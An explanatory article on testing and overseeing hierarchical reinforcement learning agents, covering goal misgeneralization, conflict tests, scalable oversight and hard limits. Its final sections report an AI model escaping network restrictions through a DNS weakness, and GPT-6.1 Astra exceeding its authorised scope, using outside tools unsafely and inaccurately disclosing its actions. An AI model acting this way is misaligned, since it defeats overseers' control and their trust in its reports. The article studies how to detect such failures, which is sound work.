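Many of BISON's failures came from the neural network that carries out the rules, which drifted into situations unlike those in the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that this network will work in new situations. The rules are a reliable guide only if each movement either leaves the high-level facts unchanged or changes them as the current rule specifies. If the arm knocks over one cup while reaching for another, the robot has followed its rules, but an observer who reads only the rules won't know why the first cup fell.

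A readable top level can also make an agent look simpler than it is. In Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues compare NEXUS's four rules, which contain four conditions, with NUDGE's 16 rules and 46 conditions. But NUDGE's rules also cover aiming and dodging, which NEXUS leaves to neural networks, so part of the complexity remains in the networks, where the rules don't show it. They say that their rules explain why the agent selects a skill, not how it carries the skill out. They have not yet tested whether people understand the agents better.

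A skill's name may also be misleading. The name "Rescue divers" describes the reward that the network trained on, but the network may have learned something else that earned the same reward. An observer who trusts the name could misread the agent's priorities even though every rule is correct.

An observer can find out what an agent is prioritising by comparing its actions with its label. Suppose the delivery robot's log shows that its high level has selected "deliver", but the robot then takes action C, even though B has a higher delivery value (8 against 6). If the low level has accurate values for both actions and chooses by their weighted sum, its weight on energy must be at least 0.29, although nothing in the log indicates that energy counts. Alternatively, the low level may have misjudged B. The observer would need to see more choices or look inside the network to tell which explanation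 is right.

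## How can learned priorities be tested before they are relied on?

Engineers can test an agent's priorities by setting up a situation where its goals call for different actions, rather than waiting for one to arise. This matters because training may contain no such situations. If the delivery robot's best action for energy was also its best action for deliveries in every training state, a perfect score doesn't show which of the two it ranks first.

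Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave two well-known examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles, but it was heading for the wrong place. In another game, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

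An engineer can add conflicts like these to training, but there are many to cover. Ten sub-goals form 45 pairs, and the right order for each pair may depend on the situation.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Many agents train on several tasks in sequence, so a conflict can also involve a goal from an earlier stage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to study such conflicts. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Most agents then trained on a second stage, usually with a different target. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it.

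The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, which form 276 pairs, and ran 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a target.

Most of the agents' choices in these mazes fitted a single ranking, rather than aimless wandering or pursuit of the most recent target. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using a common model of imperfect choice in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

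Agents generally followed shape more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Colours and shapes from the first stage kept some of their value after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new target's other feature gained much less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. In a simplified version with invented numbers, training raises the target's value to 8 and splits the increase equally between its two features. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamonds a value of 4 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the cross already has a value of 4 because it is red. Training adds only the remaining 4, which raises red to 6 and crosses to 2. The agent now values a red diamond at 10 and a red cross at 8, so it prefers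 its old target to the one it trained on last.

The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Fitted to all the agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when the researchers excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object. The corresponding figures for a version that used only the last stage of training were 77% and 72%. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so the order had only a small effect overall.

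These results come from one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of targets, and the agents had no separate high level. Still, the results give engineers a reason to find out what an agent was trained on earlier, because tests based only on its latest task could miss an older goal that still competes with the latest one.

### Building conflicts on purpose

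The can-collecting robot whose battery always ran low in the evening may have learned to charge when the battery is low, when the room is dark, when either condition holds, or only when both do. Two test situations can show which of these four rules it learned.

| Learned rule | Low battery, bright room | Full battery, dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Charge when the battery is low | Charges | Collects cans |
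| Charge when the room is dark | Collects cans | Charges |
| Charge when either is true | Charges | Charges |
| Charge only when both are true | Collects cans | Collects cans |

Each test alone would leave two possible rules.

The engineer can then vary one need at a time to find out how the robot prioritises charging. Suppose there are five cans nearby, and the engineer lowers the battery reading in small steps. The robot leaves for the dock at 30%. With 20 cans nearby, it stays until 20%. This robot trades charge against cans, as a weighted sum would. If it left at 30% however many cans there were, charging would strictly outrank collecting cans below that level, as in a lexicographic ordering. The engineer can also lower the reading halfway through a search to test whether charging can interrupt it.

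An engineer can test whether the low level follows the high level's choice by changing that choice and leaving everything else the same. In the earlier example, the delivery robot took action C even though its log showed "deliver" and B was better for deliveries. Suppose the engineer changes the choice to "charge". If the robot switches to A, the best action for energy, the high level's choice affects its behaviour in that state. If it still takes C, the log is a poor guide to what the robot will do there.

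If a robot ignores the new choice, its low level may have its own priorities, or it may never have practised charging from that state. Liu and colleagues' explorer had the second problem in low-energy states. The engineer can start with states where the high level sometimes chooses "charge" without intervention, since the low level should have practised charging there. If the network has no readable high level, the engineer first has to find the sub-goal in the activations, for example with a probe.

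The last step is to repeat the tests outside the training range, for example in a larger house or with the dock unplugged. A robot that bumps into unfamiliar furniture has lost some of its skill, but if it drives smoothly to the wrong place, its goal may be what failed to carry over. Brown and Young separately counted the mazes in which an agent reached neither object, which helps distinguish a weak preference from a failure to navigate.

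The number of tests matters too. If a robot makes the wrong choice in 1% of conflicts, it still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake. In a house where such conflicts arise 1,000 times a year, it would make about ten mistakes a year. Passing any number of battery tests also doesn't show how the robot would handle a conflict that nobody thought to include.

### Judging the parts and judging the plan

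Somebody has to decide whether the agent made the right choice in each test. This is easy when the test is whether a robot reaches its dock, but harder when an agent produces a long report. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, NeurIPS 2024) analyses how people could supervise a hierarchical agent whose full output is too long for them to check.

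One example is a model that writes essays. The high level chooses the arguments, and the low level writes them out. If an essay has ten arguments of 100 words each, a reviewer can reliably judge one written-out argument, or an outline of all ten, but not the whole essay.

Reviewers who give numerical scores need to score only the written-out arguments. An essay's score is the sum of the scores for its parts, so the high level can use those scores to learn which arguments to choose. Yan and Lipton prove that, with their algorithm, the average shortfall per essay shrinks towards zero as training continues. The low level must also be given a large bonus for ending where the high level intended. Otherwise it could write an excellent passage that leaves no good way to continue.

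Scores for the parts of an essay are not always enough to choose between those parts if reviewers have only compared versions of the same part. In the model of choices that Brown and Young also used, the chance that a reviewer prefers one version depends only on the difference in value between the two. Suppose two versions of a statistical argument are worth 4 and 2, and two versions of an anecdote are worth 3 and 1. Reviewers would prefer the better version 88% of the time in both cases. That would not change if both versions of the anecdote were worth 10 more, because the difference between them would still be 2. These comparisons therefore can't show whether the essay should use the statistics or the anecdote.

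Comparing different ways of carrying out each sub-goal can leave the priority between sub-goals undetermined. Yan and Lipton prove that, for any deterministic method of learning the high-level policy from such comparisons, there is a task where the loss stays the same however many comparisons the method gets. In such cases, reviewers also have to compare outlines.

A reviewer who compares two outlines has to imagine how the low level would write them. The reviewer can assume that it will write at its current ability, which requires tracking that ability, or that it will write every argument perfectly. Assuming perfect writing is easier, but it biases the results while the low level is still learning. In Yan and Lipton's guarantees, halving the part of the error that comes from low-level comparisons takes four times as many such comparisons under the first assumption and 16 times as many under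 the second. If low-level comparisons already cover everything on which the outlines differ, reviewers do better to skip the outlines.

The proofs assume that the low level can reach every sub-goal, and the result is only as good as the available sub-goals allow. The proofs about comparisons also assume that value is a weighted sum of known features. But the basic problem applies more widely. In the heat-pump example, reviewers could approve every sub-agent's report even though the orchestrator never asked anyone to check the warranties.

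### What a proof can guarantee

A proof can cover every situation that meets its assumptions, including those that were never tested. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) prove a limit on the reward an agent can lose when its higher level plans with a simplified model of the environment.

The map groups the agent's detailed states into regions, such as rooms. For each move, it lists the reward the agent should collect inside its current region and its chance of reaching each neighbouring region, discounted for the time this takes. The map is *realizable* if, for every move, some option comes close to these figures from every point where the agent can enter the region. The map must also be optimistic, which means its figures can't be lower than what some option could achieve.

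Let a be the largest shortfall in reward and b the largest shortfall in the discounted chance of reaching a region. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the guarantee can be written as

loss ≤ (a + bN / (1 − γ_H)) / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of regions, γ is the discount factor for single steps and γ_H is the discount factor for moves on the map.

The robot with two doors shows why the choice of regions matters. Its goal is 4 steps from the far door and 10 steps from the near one. With γ = 0.95, the discounted chance of reaching the goal is 0.95⁴ = 0.81 from the far door and 0.60 from the near one. If the map treats the second room as one region and ignores which door the robot used, an optimistic map has to list at least 0.81, so the shortfall b is at least 0.21, which is too large for a useful guarantee. If the map makes each doorway a separate region, the high level can choose the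 far door and avoid the four wasted steps.

Small errors can still add up. Suppose the new map has four regions, γ_H is 0.9, a is 0 and b is 0.01. The limit on the loss is then 8, and the most the robot could earn is 20. Reducing b to 0.001 lowers the limit to 0.8. The real loss may be much smaller, since the formula covers the worst case.

Cipollone and colleagues also present an algorithm, RARL, that learns the options. For each move, it searches for the option that collects the most reward while keeping the chance of reaching the intended region above a minimum. The proof for RARL assumes that the map's probabilities are nearly right and that its rewards, if wrong, are too high. It also assumes that options learned early still work when later ones change where the agent enters a region. RARL can correct the map's rewards during training but not its division into regions.

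The proof limits the loss from dividing the work between levels, but it doesn't show that the reward is right. If the reward takes no account of the trees beside a house, a robot with a near-optimal policy may still cut them down. The engineer still has to test whether the reward matches what people want.

### Limits that override the weights

RARL's minimum chances apply on average, so a single run can still go wrong. A hard limit instead blocks particular actions every time. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted value from the set of allowed actions, L(s):

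choose the action a in L(s) that maximises w · Q(s, a)

If a limit rules out C, the delivery robot with equal weights takes A, for a total of 11 instead of 13. Changing the weights cannot make it choose C.

Hard limits can also block useful actions. Suppose a can-collecting robot can drive 100 metres on a full battery, and a limit makes it turn back when it has just enough charge to return to its dock, so it can search up to 50 metres away. If the engineer adds 20% to the charge kept for the return trip, to allow for detours, the range falls to about 45 metres. With cans spread evenly over an open floor, the robot gives up about 17% of the cans it could have reached, even if it would rarely have needed the extra charge. The extra charge also wouldn't help if the dock were unplugged.

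A limit works only if it covers every route to the outcome it is meant to prevent. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model used a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. Training can make such gaps more dangerous, because an agent may earn reward for completing its task by getting round a limit.

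### Staying in scope: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI says that incident involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It shelved the release in late September, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before a task was complete. All three articles draw on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

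Finishing a task and staying in scope conflict whenever the quickest way to finish needs a step that the user hasn't authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described balancing the two as difficult. The reports don't identify a particular mechanism behind the fault, and OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. Training may have given finishing too much weight, or the model may have misjudged what users had authorised.

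Conflict tests could help separate these explanations. Testers could give the model the same task and the same forbidden tool each time, varying only how much the tool would help. If the model used the tool more often when it was more useful, that would suggest a trade-off between finishing the task and staying in scope. Testers could also compare an explicit ban with one the model has to infer from context. If the model respected only the explicit ban, misjudgement would be the more likely explanation. Because the model's accounts of its own actions were unreliable, testers would have to check a separate record of what it did.
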